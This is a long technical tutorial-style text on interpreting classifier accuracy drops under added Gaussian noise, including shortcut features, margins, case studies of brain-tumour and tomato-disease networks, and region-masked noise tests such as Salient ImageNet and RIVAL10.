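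Low-frequency features can be unintended. A cow's overall shape is a low-frequency feature, but so is the green of the pasture. Both low-frequency and high-frequency features can predict the label. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images filtered down to simple blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%. When the images kept only high-frequency detail that people can barely see, accuracy was about 50%.

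Frequency doesn't fully explain the effects of training with noise. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at each frequency, and accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. If frequency alone mattered, accuracy should have risen. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies that matter also depend on the dataset, the training method and the network's design.

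The drop in accuracy from lost detail also depends on the labels. Achddou, Di Martino and Sapiro (2020) tested this in *Nested Learning for Multi-Granular Tasks* by warping CIFAR-10 images as turbulent air would. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.0% at naming the broad group and from 75.9% to 28.4% at naming the exact class. Part of the difference arises because guessing correctly is easier with fewer groups, and warping isn't the same as adding noise. Still, a classifier that tells cows from cars would plausibly lose less accuracy under noise than one that tells cattle breeds apart, whatever features either of them used.

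### From features to accuracy

Whether a feature survives noise affects accuracy through the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the prediction changes. This relationship is exact for a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels and picks one of two classes depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold.

Noise can change this classifier's answer only by moving the image towards the threshold, along the direction set by the weights. Movement in any other direction leaves the total unchanged. However many pixels the image has, the noise along that one direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A correctly classified image with margin m therefore stays correct with probability

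Φ(m / σ)

This is the earlier result in another form. If two classes differ by a pattern s and the threshold is halfway between them, the margin m is ‖s‖/2, so m/σ equals d′/2.

Suppose two linear classifiers are trained on the same X-rays. One uses only an unintended feature, a patch of 50 × 50 pixels that is 0.02 brighter in every image with a fracture. The patch's strength is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the margin is 0.5. The other uses only the fracture, a line of 36 pixels with a contrast of 0.05. The line's strength is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, so the margin is 0.15. Apart from the patch and the line, which don't overlap, the images are identical.

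The experimenter can test both classifiers with noise at σ = 0.1, and can also reverse the shortcut by removing the patch from images with a fracture and adding it to images without one.

| Share of images misclassified | Classifier using the patch | Classifier using the fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0% | 0% |
| With noise, σ = 0.1 | about 3 in 10 million | 6.7% |
| Patch reversed, no noise | 100% | 0% |

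The classifier using the patch ranks higher on the noise test because it loses practically no accuracy, while the one using the fracture loses 6.7 points. But the patch classifier gets every image wrong once the patch switches sides, and the fracture classifier is unaffected. The ranking is the same at every noise level σ, because the classifier with the larger margin is always more accurate. If the fracture were the stronger pattern, the fracture classifier would rank higher, but only because the ranking depends on the features' strengths and not on which feature is unintended.

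A classifier that used both features would also do well under noise. If it weighted each pattern as the best detector would, its margin would be 0.52, slightly more than with the patch alone. It would still misclassify every image if the patch were reversed, because the patch would outweigh the fracture.

The boundary between two classes in a neural network is usually curved, so Φ(m/σ) is only an approximation for these networks, and the distance to the nearest error can be a poor predictor of the effect of random noise. The example still shows that a classifier can rely entirely on a shortcut and lose little accuracy when noise is added.

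### Networks prefer strong and simple signals

Controlled experiments suggest that networks learn features based on how strong and consistent the features are, regardless of what they mean. The example therefore matters in practice, because a network may not learn the core feature.

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested this with computer-drawn images built from ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each class was a pair of features on a black background, such as a plus sign with a blue circle, so either feature was enough to identify the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on five such classes at a time, then showed it images that combined features from different classes and recorded which feature determined its answer.

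The network preferred features that covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff made the largest features small and the smallest ones large, the order of preference reversed. With size held constant, the network showed no strong preference for shape, texture or colour. It preferred a feature less if the feature varied more within its class, looked more like another class's feature, or was missing from some of the class's training images. Wolff and Wolff call these three properties "noise", but they don't mean pixel noise.

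Wolff and Wolff also re-examined the well-known finding that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. In the original test images, one object's texture covered the whole picture, including the background, while another object's shape filled only part of it. When a ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 21.4% of the time. After they blanked out the texture around the shape, that figure rose to 66.3%. The network hadn't changed, so its apparent bias toward texture depended partly on how much of the picture the texture covered.

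A network can prefer a shortcut for reasons other than its strength. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a small two-layer network can learn a simple shortcut and miss the intended rule. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as XOR. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label in nearly all training examples. The network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on batches of examples.

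The shortcut is simpler than the XOR rule because the network can read it from one value instead of combining two. The weights for the shortcut grow exponentially early in training. The network then classifies nearly all examples correctly and with large margins, so these examples have little effect on later weight updates, and learning of the XOR rule stalls. As input length grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut matches the label and 0% where it doesn't. This happens even with roughly as much training data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

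The proof assumes that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare. When LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with a larger, constant share of exceptions, the network could learn the XOR rule later in training, though it also retained the shortcut. They didn't test the network with noise, but a short calculation shows that noise would be a poor way to tell the two rules apart, because the ideal version of each has a margin of 1. With σ = 0.5 on this scale from −1 to +1, the shortcut rule would be wrong 2.3% of the time and the XOR rule 4.4%.

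### Shortcuts that noise can disrupt

Networks also learn fragile shortcuts. In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019) planted three kinds in CIFAR-10 images. They converted the images to greyscale and enlarged them to 224 × 224 pixels. In one version, they turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, depending on the class. In another, they brightened or darkened the whole image by up to 50 grey levels, with the amount depending on the class, and added slight grain. In the last, they changed a single pixel whose position and shade varied around values specific to the class.

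Malhotra and colleagues trained two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, on each version. Both were almost perfect on test images with the same planted cue. When the cue was removed, accuracy fell nearly to chance, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better in the single-pixel version. With the black-and-white pixels or the single pixel, giving images another class's cue reduced accuracy to chance or below. The networks had therefore relied on one pixel out of 50,176 more than on the object. Training a network on the unmodified images first didn't prevent this.

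Changing a network's first layer can reduce this preference. Malhotra and colleagues replaced that layer in VGG-16 with fixed filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges of set widths and angles. The network then relied far less on the planted cues, though it still had some trouble with the brightness shift. People seem to have a similar constraint. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) found that people learning new categories focused on shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the category better.

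None of these experiments added Gaussian noise to the test images, but d′ gives a rough idea of its likely effect on each cue. The brightness shift would still be easy to detect. If the ten classes were evenly spaced between 50 grey levels darker and 50 brighter, neighbouring classes would differ by about 0.044 at every pixel. Over the whole image, this gives a strength of 9.8 and a d′ of 98 at σ = 0.1. Natural differences in brightness between photographs would obscure the shift much more than the noise would.

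The single pixel is far more vulnerable. If it is 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, a detector that knew its exact position would have a d′ of 3 and an error rate of 6.7%. A detector that didn't know the position could confuse it with about 68 other pixels that noise alone had brightened by at least 0.3. The actual number would be smaller because the planted pixel stayed near a typical position for its class. Even so, a network that relied on a pixel of this contrast would probably lose much of its accuracy, and the usual reading of a large drop would then be correct.

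The effect of noise on the cue of scattered black and white pixels would depend on how the network used them. At σ = 0.1, they would still stand out clearly from mid-grey surroundings. At σ = 0.26, the fourth level in ImageNet-C, clipping alone turns about 5% of mid-grey pixels pure black or white, roughly as many as the planted cue did. A detector designed for this noise could still distinguish the classes by counting such pixels over the whole image. But the densities would no longer match those learned by a network trained only on clean images, so that network could fail even though the information was still there.

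## How to read a small loss and a large loss of accuracy

Several causes can produce the same drop in accuracy, so anyone reading a noise test has to work out which one applies. In two papers from 2026, noise reduced a brain-tumour classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point and a tomato-disease classifier's by 58. These results are weak evidence that the tomato network had learned a shortcut or that the brain network hadn't.

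### A drop of four images

The classifier in *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone* sorts MRI scans into 15 classes, one of them for normal brains. The researchers added four levels of noise to their 508 test scans. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of scans.

| σ | Accuracy | Correct scans out of 508 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.21% | 504 |
| 0.005 | 99.21% | 504 |
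| 0.01 | 99.21% | 504 |
| 0.05 | 99.0% | 503 |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 500 |

The drop in accuracy at σ = 0.1 comes to four scans, too few to rule out chance (p is at least 0.125 in McNemar's exact test). The choice of patients made a larger difference. The researchers picked the best version of the network using 579 validation scans from the same collection, and its accuracy on those scans was 96.9%. This is 2.3 points below the test score, a gap about three times the drop under noise.

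The researchers concluded that the model is robust to noise and to a moderate loss of resolution, and that this supports its use in clinics. They also mentioned that noise augmentation might have helped. They didn't use the noise test to argue that the model avoids shortcuts. Their evidence that it looks at the tumour comes mainly from Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas that most influenced a prediction. They judged these maps by eye because the dataset has no tumour outlines to compare them with.

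A reader who takes the four-scan drop as evidence against shortcuts is therefore adding their own conclusion, and the drop has several other possible explanations.

### The noise may be too weak to remove anything

On a scale from 0 to 1, noise at σ = 0.005 changes a typical pixel by about one grey level, and noise at 0.01 by two or three. Noise this weak is barely a test, so unchanged accuracy at those levels means little. Even the result at 0.1 is uncertain, because the paper doesn't state whether the researchers added the noise before or after standardising the pixels. If they added it afterwards, its level on the 0-to-1 scale was only about 0.02.

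To check what a small loss means, the experimenter can keep raising σ until accuracy collapses and compare that level with the one at which people can no longer read the scans. The brain-tumour test stopped while accuracy was still 98.4%, so it did not find a noise level that hid something the network needed. An experimenter who has a particular cue in mind can also calculate its d′ at the chosen σ. A cue with a d′ of 6 is still easy to detect, so a small drop at that noise level is no evidence that the network ignores it.

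Lowering an image's resolution can remove patterns that survive added noise. The same researchers shrank the scans and enlarged them again, and accuracy stayed at 99.21% down to half the original resolution. If the software averaged neighbouring pixels when it shrank the scans, it would have erased the one-grey-level checkerboard from the previous section, which is still easy to detect after adding noise at σ = 0.1. Together, the two results suggest that the network doesn't need the finest detail in these scans.

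Tests with noise or half resolution provide little evidence about coarse cues, and a collection of scans can contain many. The original files in this dataset had different dimensions, and the researchers resized them all to 224 × 224 pixels. If the scans for one disease mostly came from a source that used wide images, resizing would squeeze all those heads in the same way, and neither noise nor half resolution would hide the distortion. This is a guess, but anyone with the original files could test it by trying to predict the diagnosis from the width and height alone.

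### Training on noisy images can buy a small drop

*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* shows how easily a developer can obtain a small drop in accuracy under noise. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the share of noisy training images in nine steps from 0% to 100%. They trained ten networks for each setting and tested them on clean photographs and on a set in which every photograph had the same kind and strength of noise as the noisy training images.

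Adding Gaussian noise to just 5% of the training images substantially raised accuracy on noisy test images, and the improvement levelled off at about 10%. The clearest figures are for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. When it replaced 20% of the pixels, networks trained only on clean images classified about 25% of the test photographs correctly. When 10% to 20% of the training images were noisy, this rose to about 91%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from about 93% to between 91% and 92%. The gap in accuracy between clean and noisy photographs therefore shrank from nearly 70 points to about one.

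All these networks learned from the same photographs and labels, so any unintended feature in CIFAR-10 was available both to the networks with the large drop and to those with the small one. Training with noise may have changed which features they used, since Yin and colleagues found that it shifts networks towards coarser information, but coarse information can also be unintended. A one-point drop alone doesn't show whether a network never used a fragile shortcut or was trained on 4,500 noisy pictures.

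The brain-tumour network was also trained with noise, at σ = 0.005. This is a twentieth of the strongest test level, σ = 0.1, so it probably doesn't explain the network's tolerance at that level by itself. But the researchers also blended pairs of scans, erased random patches and varied the brightness during training, and the combination might matter. Training a second copy of the network without noise and comparing their drops in accuracy would directly test the effect of the training noise.

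Someone who has only downloaded a finished network can't do that, but they can instead try a disturbance that the developers are unlikely to have used in training. Tolerance from noise augmentation can be narrow. In the experiment by Ford and colleagues, the noise-trained network lost most of its advantage once JPEG compression had slightly altered the noise.

### Strong shortcuts and cues that back each other up

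A shortcut can also survive the noise because it is large or has high contrast, as the patch on the X-rays did. Raising σ may not help, because the object could become unreadable before the shortcut does. The experimenter has to change the suspected feature itself and check whether the predictions change with it.

Redundant cues are harder to spot because accuracy can stay high even when each cue is fragile. Suppose three separate cues all point to the right label, and the network answers correctly whenever it can read at least one of them. At a certain σ, noise hides each cue in 30% of pictures, independently of the others. It hides all three in only 0.3³ = 2.7% of pictures, so accuracy falls by 2.7 points.

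If one of the three cues is unintended, the experimenter can check whether the classifier relies on it by repeating the noise test on pictures that lack it. By the same calculation, the noise hides both remaining cues in 9% of these pictures. If the drop in accuracy grows from about 3 points to 9, the classifier was using the suspected cue when noise hid the other two. Accuracy on clean pictures wouldn't reveal this, because either remaining cue is enough without noise.

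Real networks don't combine cues this neatly, and a network that needs two cues to agree would lose more accuracy. But training images often contain redundant cues, as in Wolff and Wolff's experiment, where each class had two features that could identify it.

### The test set may contain the same shortcut

Adding noise to a test set doesn't change which cues go with which labels. For example, one hospital might have supplied most of the scans of a certain tumour, and its scanner might leave a recognisable border. That border would predict the tumour in the training scans, the clean test scans and the noisy test scans, so a network that used it would score well on all three.

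The brain-tumour researchers partly addressed this problem. They removed 51 exact duplicates and put all scans from the same patient into the same subset, so the network could gain nothing from recognising a patient. Their duplicate check compares a code for each file that changes if even one pixel changes, so it would miss cropped or recompressed copies. All the scans also came from a single collection on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. Even with the patients separated, scans from the same hospital or original website could appear in different subsets.

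The researchers recommend testing the model on scans from other institutions, which would be the most informative next step. The first result to check is its accuracy on those scans without added noise. If that fell far below 99%, the network's tolerance of noise on the original scans would be no reason to trust the features it uses. If it stayed high, cues peculiar to the original collection would become a less likely explanation, though the new scans could share some of them.

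### What a small drop does support

A small drop supports a narrow claim: at this σ, the model does not depend on patterns that this noise makes unreadable to it.

"Unreadable to it" means unreadable to the network under test. A person or an ideal detector may stop detecting a pattern at a quite different noise level. If the network doesn't "depend" on a pattern, its correct answers on these test images don't require that pattern. The network may still use it alongside other evidence, like the cow classifier that used the grass to some extent but didn't need it.

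A small loss of accuracy is most informative when the experimenter suspects a specific, fragile cue. For example, a small drop at a σ that hides a single altered pixel would be good evidence that a network had not learned the one-pixel shortcut that Malhotra and colleagues planted. Nobody has named such a cue for the brain-tumour classifier, so its result shows only that the network still correctly classifies most of 508 scans from one collection without whatever the noise hides.

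### A collapse under barely visible noise

Gunasekaran, Rajkumar and Kirubhadharsini (2026), in *A biologically structured hierarchical vision transformer-CNN framework*, trained several networks to recognise nine tomato diseases and pests, along with healthy leaves. Their "flat" convolutional network, which chose among all ten classes at once, correctly classified 99.3% of 2,180 clean test photographs. Its accuracy fell to 92.3% with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02 and to 41.0% at σ = 0.05. Always choosing the most common class would have scored about 30%.

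Gunasekaran and colleagues infer from the collapse in accuracy that the network relies strongly on local texture. Even if they are right, the texture may belong to the leaf spots, which are part of the disease and not a shortcut. In a second system, the researchers used convolutional networks to separate similar diseases because such networks are good at capturing local features, such as the patterns and textures of the damaged areas. If those textures are a proper basis for diagnosis in the second system, they aren't an unintended feature in the first.

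Texture could be an unintended feature if it came from something other than the leaf, such as the surface behind it or the grain of a particular camera. The drop in accuracy doesn't show where the texture came from. Heat maps from the second system's convolutional networks mostly highlighted the diseased parts of the leaves, but the researchers made these maps for only a few examples, and not for the flat network whose accuracy collapsed.

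The noise may also have been too weak to destroy the leaf spots. The researchers added it after standardising the pixels, so σ = 0.05 corresponds to about 0.05 × 0.225 = 0.011 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than three grey levels. This is about a seventh of the weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The lower noise level, at which accuracy had already fallen by 7 points, is about one grey level.

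At σ = 0.011, a speck of 3 × 3 pixels that is 0.05 darker than the leaf around it has a d′ of about 13, so an ideal detector would almost never miss it. A person would hardly notice the noise. Real spots are usually larger and darker. An ordinary network is a worse detector than the ideal one, but lost information is still unlikely to explain a 58-point drop in accuracy. The noise is also unlikely to hide unintended features unless they are extremely faint.

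### A network of the same design stayed accurate

In the second system, a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and compares them with one another, first assigns the leaf to one of four groups: bacterial, fungal, pest-associated or healthy. If the group is fungal or pest-associated, a convolutional network trained only on that group then names the disease or pest. The researchers gave these specialist networks the same design (EfficientNet-B0), starting weights, learning rate and number of training rounds as the flat network.

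| Network | Clean | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat convolutional network, ten classes | 99.3% | 92.3% | 41.0% |
| Specialist for five fungal diseases | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Specialist for three pest-associated classes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat vision transformer, ten classes | 96.3% | 96.2% | 94.8% |

*(σ is measured after standardising.)*

The fungal specialist lost only one point of accuracy, although it has to tell five leaf diseases apart largely by their spots. If noise this faint made the texture of the spots useless to a convolutional network, the specialist should have lost much more. The flat network confused several of the same fungal diseases with other classes.

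Splitting the task into biological groups may make the system more robust, as Gunasekaran and colleagues conclude, but the networks also differed in other ways. The researchers weighted the flat network's training errors by the rarity of the class, so a mistake on the rarest class counted about 14 times as much as one on the most common, but they didn't do this for the specialists. The weighting can't be the whole explanation, since the flat transformer had it too and stayed accurate. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the flat convolutional network was trained with image augmentation. Each result comes from one training run, so an unlucky run is possible. Training the flat network five more times, with and without the weighting, would settle much of this.

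The complete two-stage system's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 97.4% at the higher noise level, a difference of about nine photographs. That difference isn't very reliable either, because the paper elsewhere reports 58 errors among the 2,180 clean photographs, which gives an accuracy of 97.3% rather than 97.8%.

### The noise may simply be unfamiliar

A network can fail on noisy images even when they still contain all the information it needs. On a smooth part of a clean leaf, most filters in the first layer respond weakly. Noise adds small, random edges and dots everywhere, and the filters respond to them. The next layers then receive combinations of responses that never occurred in training, so they have not been trained to ignore them. For the tomato network, this explanation seems more likely than lost information. The network may even be sensitive to texture in a different sense from the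 one the researchers had in mind, because noise adds a fine texture to the leaf as well as disturbing the existing texture.

To test this explanation, the experimenter can train another copy of the classifier with some noisy images. If the copy does well under noise, the noisy images must still contain enough information to identify the classes. In the CIFAR-10 study, networks trained on clean images correctly classified about 25% of the photographs with heavy salt-and-pepper noise, while networks trained with noise correctly classified about 91%. Most of the clean-trained networks' errors therefore did not occur because the noise had made the objects unrecognisable.

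This check shows that the noise left some usable evidence, which could be the object's shape or a coarse shortcut. It doesn't show that the feature used by the first network survived, because the retrained network may solve the task with different features.

If even the retrained network fails, the noise has probably destroyed features that the task requires. If people can't name the disease in the noisy photographs either, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the noise has removed the core features as well.

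### Some designs resist noise better than others

Details of a network's design can also greatly change the drop in accuracy. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 ready-made networks on ImageNet photographs with and without Gaussian noise. They then compared pairs that differed in one respect, and trained more networks to check their findings. The table shows some of their results, all for vision transformers, with the drops calculated from the accuracies.

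| Network and images | Clean | Noisy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, ImageNet | 75.5% | 40.3% | 35.1 |
| Small, ImageNet | 81.4% | 62.4% | 19.0 |
| Base, ImageNet | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 |
| Large, ImageNet | 85.8% | 76.6% | 9.2 |
| Older base version, input of 224 × 224 pixels, ImageNet | 81.8% | 60.9% | 20.9 |
| Older base version, input of 384 × 384 pixels, ImageNet | 84.2% | 54.9% | 29.3 |
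| CLIP network, pixels divided by about 0.27, pet photographs | 93.8% | 76.3% | 17.5 |
| CLIP network, pixels divided by 0.5, pet photographs | 95.2% | 87.2% | 8.0 |

The first four networks were trained on the same collections of images, yet their drop in accuracy still varies with their size by a factor of almost four. Kim and colleagues emphasize the size of the input and of the first layer's filters more than the size of the network. They ranked all 1,174 networks by accuracy, once with noise and once without, and looked at how far each network's rank changed. This measure gives different results from the drop in percentage points, which is another reason to publish the accuracies themselves.

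Averaging explains several of Kim and colleagues' findings. A larger filter in the first layer can average the noise over more pixels, and they proved that doubling the width of a smoothing filter can cut the remaining noise power to a quarter. Shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels across, with proper smoothing, leaves about a third of the noise power in each pixel.

Pooling, the step that shrinks the maps inside a convolutional network, matters for a similar reason. Averaging four neighbouring values halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Taking the largest of the four tends to select the value the noise has raised most, so in a uniform area the result is too high by about one standard deviation of the noise. When Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling near the start of a ResNet-50, accuracy on noisy photographs of aircraft rose from 27.3% to 43.1%,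 but accuracy on noisy photographs of birds hardly changed, from 26.1% to 26.8%.

The last two rows of the table show that the accuracy drop can change a great deal while the information in the images stays the same. The researchers took a CLIP network, which had first learned from pictures paired with text, and trained it further to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. Changing only the constants used to standardise the pixels cut the drop by more than half. Dividing by a different number rescales the picture and the noise equally, so the d′ of every pattern stays the same and no feature, intended or unintended, becomes easier to detect.

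These experiments don't rule out that a network's design affects the drop in accuracy by changing which features the network learns. Experimenters can check this by training several designs on the same data. If only one network's accuracy collapses, they should examine its design and training run before attributing the collapse to a shortcut in the data. If every network's accuracy collapses at a noise level that people hardly notice, it becomes more plausible that they all learned the same fragile feature.

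### The kind of error can say more than the accuracy

The tomato network's 41% accuracy at the higher noise level doesn't show which leaves it got wrong. It recognised none of the leaves with bacterial spot. The test set should contain about 255 of these, so this disease accounts for roughly 12 of the 58 percentage points lost. The average share of images recognised per class was 45%, which is higher than the overall accuracy, so the network generally did worse on common classes than on rare ones. It could still tell some diseases apart, since always naming the most common class would have given an average of 10%.

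The next step is to check how the network misclassified the bacterial spot leaves. If it assigned nearly all of them to one other disease, the noise may resemble the marks of that disease. If it spread them over many classes, the noise has more likely hidden the features it relied on to recognise bacterial spot.

In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2022) used a method that keeps such differences visible. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or a ring. Lenses are rare, so the researchers trained their networks on simulated ones, made by adding an artificial distorted source to real pictures of large elliptical galaxies.

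One comparison used two networks trained on the same simulated gravitational lenses but on different non-lenses. Network A's non-lenses were elliptical galaxies without the added source, so only the source distinguished the classes. Network B's were random objects from the sky, including spiral galaxies and stars. For network B, an elliptical galaxy was therefore good evidence of a lens even without the source, which makes it an unintended feature.

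Jacobs and colleagues kept the test images in separate groups, including 5,000 simulated lenses, 5,000 plain elliptical galaxies and 5,000 random objects. They varied one property at a time, such as colour, blur or added Gaussian noise, and recorded the score each network gave the correct class.

Suppose the noise hides the faint arcs but leaves the bright elliptical galaxy visible. A network that depends on the arcs should start to miss lenses, while one that depends on the galaxy should keep classifying both real lenses and plain elliptical galaxies as lenses. In the extreme case, with equal numbers of both, each network would be right half the time, but the first would miss every lens and the second would raise a false alarm for every plain galaxy. This is a prediction from the design of the training sets, not a measured result, but it shows why an experimenter should count the two kinds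 of error separately.

Jacobs and colleagues did find an unintended dependence with a different test, in which they changed the blur that the telescope and the atmosphere give to each point of light. Both networks were highly sensitive to the exact blur. The researchers traced this to a weakness in the training sets, whose simulated lenses had their own version of it. More reassuringly, the networks were also highly sensitive to covering up the light of the distant galaxy, which a lens finder ought to use.

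### From a result to the next check

The readings in this table assume that the test set is large enough to measure the drop reliably.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drop at low σ only | The model tolerates weak noise | Whether the noise hid anything from it | Raise σ until accuracy collapses |
| Small drop up to the highest σ that people can read, with no noise in training | The model does not depend on patterns that this noise makes unreadable to it | Strong shortcuts, redundant cues, and shortcuts shared by the training and test sets | Change the suspected feature; test on images from another source |
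| Small drop after training with noise | The training achieved its aim | Which features the model uses | Train a copy without noise; try a different disturbance |
| Large drop at a σ that people hardly notice | The model reacts badly to this noise | Whether the cause is unfamiliar input, the design, the training run or a very fragile feature | Train a copy with some noisy images; repeat with other designs and training runs |
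| Large drop at a σ that hides the object from people | The noise probably destroyed core features | Whether the model also uses unintended ones | Repeat at lower σ |
| Large drop mostly in a few classes, or towards one label | The noise hides what identifies those classes, or resembles that label | Whether the cue involved is core or unintended | List the wrong labels by class and look at the images |

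## Adding noise only to the object or only to the background

The region noise test adds noise to the cow and the pasture separately. If a cow classifier's accuracy drops a lot with noise on the pasture but only a little with noise on the cow, the classifier probably has a problem, but the two accuracy drops aren't enough to identify it.

### The procedure

The experimenter needs a mask for every test image. A mask is a grid with one number per pixel, usually 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside. A soft mask also has values in between. The noisy image is

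x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here m is the mask, z is the grid of random values, and ⊙ means multiplying the two grids pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 1 gets noise at the full level σ, a pixel with 0.5 gets half that level, and a pixel with 0 stays clean.

1. Obtain a mask of the object in each test image.
2. Measure accuracy on the clean images.
3. Add noise to the object, using m, and measure accuracy again.
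4. Add noise to the background of the same images, using 1 − m with the same σ, and measure accuracy.
5. Compare the two accuracy drops.
6. Add noise to both regions at once and measure accuracy a last time.

Published versions of the test usually leave out step 6, but it adds almost no work and can change the conclusion. The accuracies below are invented.

| Noise on | Classifier A | Classifier B |
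|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Object | 60% | 90% |
| Background | 93% | 91% |
| Both | 55% | 40% |

Classifier A depends mainly on the object. Classifier B loses only a few points when either the object or the background is noisy, but 55 points when both are. It can use either region when the other is noisy, so the small losses don't show that it tolerates noise.

### How Singla and Feizi made masks for ImageNet

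Someone who draws masks by hand has to decide beforehand which features might be unintended. Singla and Feizi instead took candidate features from a trained network and asked people to judge them.

Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the neurons of such networks often respond to things people can recognise. Each of the 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer adds to the score of each class with a certain weight. For each class, they took the images that the network assigned to it, multiplied each neuron's average activation on those images by its weight for that class, and kept the five neurons with the highest products.

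Five crowd workers then judged each neuron. They saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of the areas responsible, and copies that the researchers had altered to activate it even more. The altered copies help when a heat map is ambiguous. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. If most workers placed the feature in the background or on a separate object, Singla and Feizi counted it as spurious.

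They did this for 232 classes, which gave 1,160 features. The workers judged 160 of them spurious and 1,000 core, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious.

For each neuron, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and used their heat maps as soft masks. In a second study, workers compared heat maps from the images with the strongest and weakest activation among those 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, a majority said that both highlighted the same thing. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images.

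The method can find only features that one network's five strongest neurons per class respond to, so a classifier may rely on features that have no mask. The images also come from ImageNet's training set, and most networks tested on them were trained on them with their labels. This raises the networks' clean accuracy above what they would score on new photographs.

### What noise on those regions did

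Singla and Feizi define "core accuracy" as accuracy when noise is added to the spurious regions, because this leaves only the core features undisturbed. "Spurious accuracy" is accuracy when noise is added to the core regions. A good model should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

They used σ = 0.25 for single features, close to ImageNet-C's fourth level, because people can still see what the images show. Their most striking result is for the class "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the clean images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, reduced accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core features, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6. With 65 images per feature, those drops are at least 27 images and at most 3, far too large a difference to be chance.

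In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it compares the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core one. That core feature may be a minor part of the object, or a part the network doesn't need when the rest of the object is intact. The evidence is much stronger for "drake", where noise on each spurious feature reduced accuracy more than noise on any core feature.

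Singla and Feizi also combined the masks in each image and tested four standard networks at several noise levels. Accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the noise was on the core or the spurious regions, and they concluded that the networks don't distinguish between the two. The effect varied widely between classes, though. The ResNet-50 classified all the clean images of triumphal arches and ostriches correctly. When noise of σ = 2.0 hid nearly everything in the spurious regions, it still classified about 40% of the arches correctly but almost none of the ostriches.

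### RIVAL10 and relative foreground sensitivity

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) used masks drawn by workers who had passed a qualifying test. Its dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as "ship", "deer" and "truck". Each photograph has a mask of the whole object and a mask of each attribute it shows from a list of 18, such as wheels, horns or a beak.

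Moayeri and colleagues compared networks trained in very different ways. They kept each network's existing layers fixed and trained only a new final layer to classify images into the ten classes. Every network then scored above 90% on clean test images. They added noise to the object and to the background separately, at seven evenly spaced levels from σ = 0.12 to 0.82, with ten random draws per image at each level.

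A network that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy in either region, so the gap between its two accuracies has to be small. Moayeri and colleagues corrected for this with a measure they call relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with that average. If the average is 94.5%, for example, the most extreme pair is 100% and 89%, a gap of 11 points. RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

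| Accuracy, noise on object | Accuracy, noise on background | Gap | Largest possible gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 15 points | 45 points | 0.33 |
| 93% | 96% | 3 points | 11 points | 0.27 |
| 10% | 50% | 40 points | 60 points | 0.67 |

When both accuracies are close to 100%, a gap of 3 points gives almost as high an RFS as a gap of 15 points at lower accuracies. The correction is meant to do this, but it also magnifies the effect of chance. Suppose the test set has 200 images, and in each condition the classifier's result changes on two of them, narrowing the gap. The accuracies in the second row become 94% and 95%, and RFS falls from 0.27 to 0.09. The same change in the first row lowers RFS only from 0.33 to 0.29. An RFS calculated from two high accuracies therefore needs a large test set and a confidence interval.

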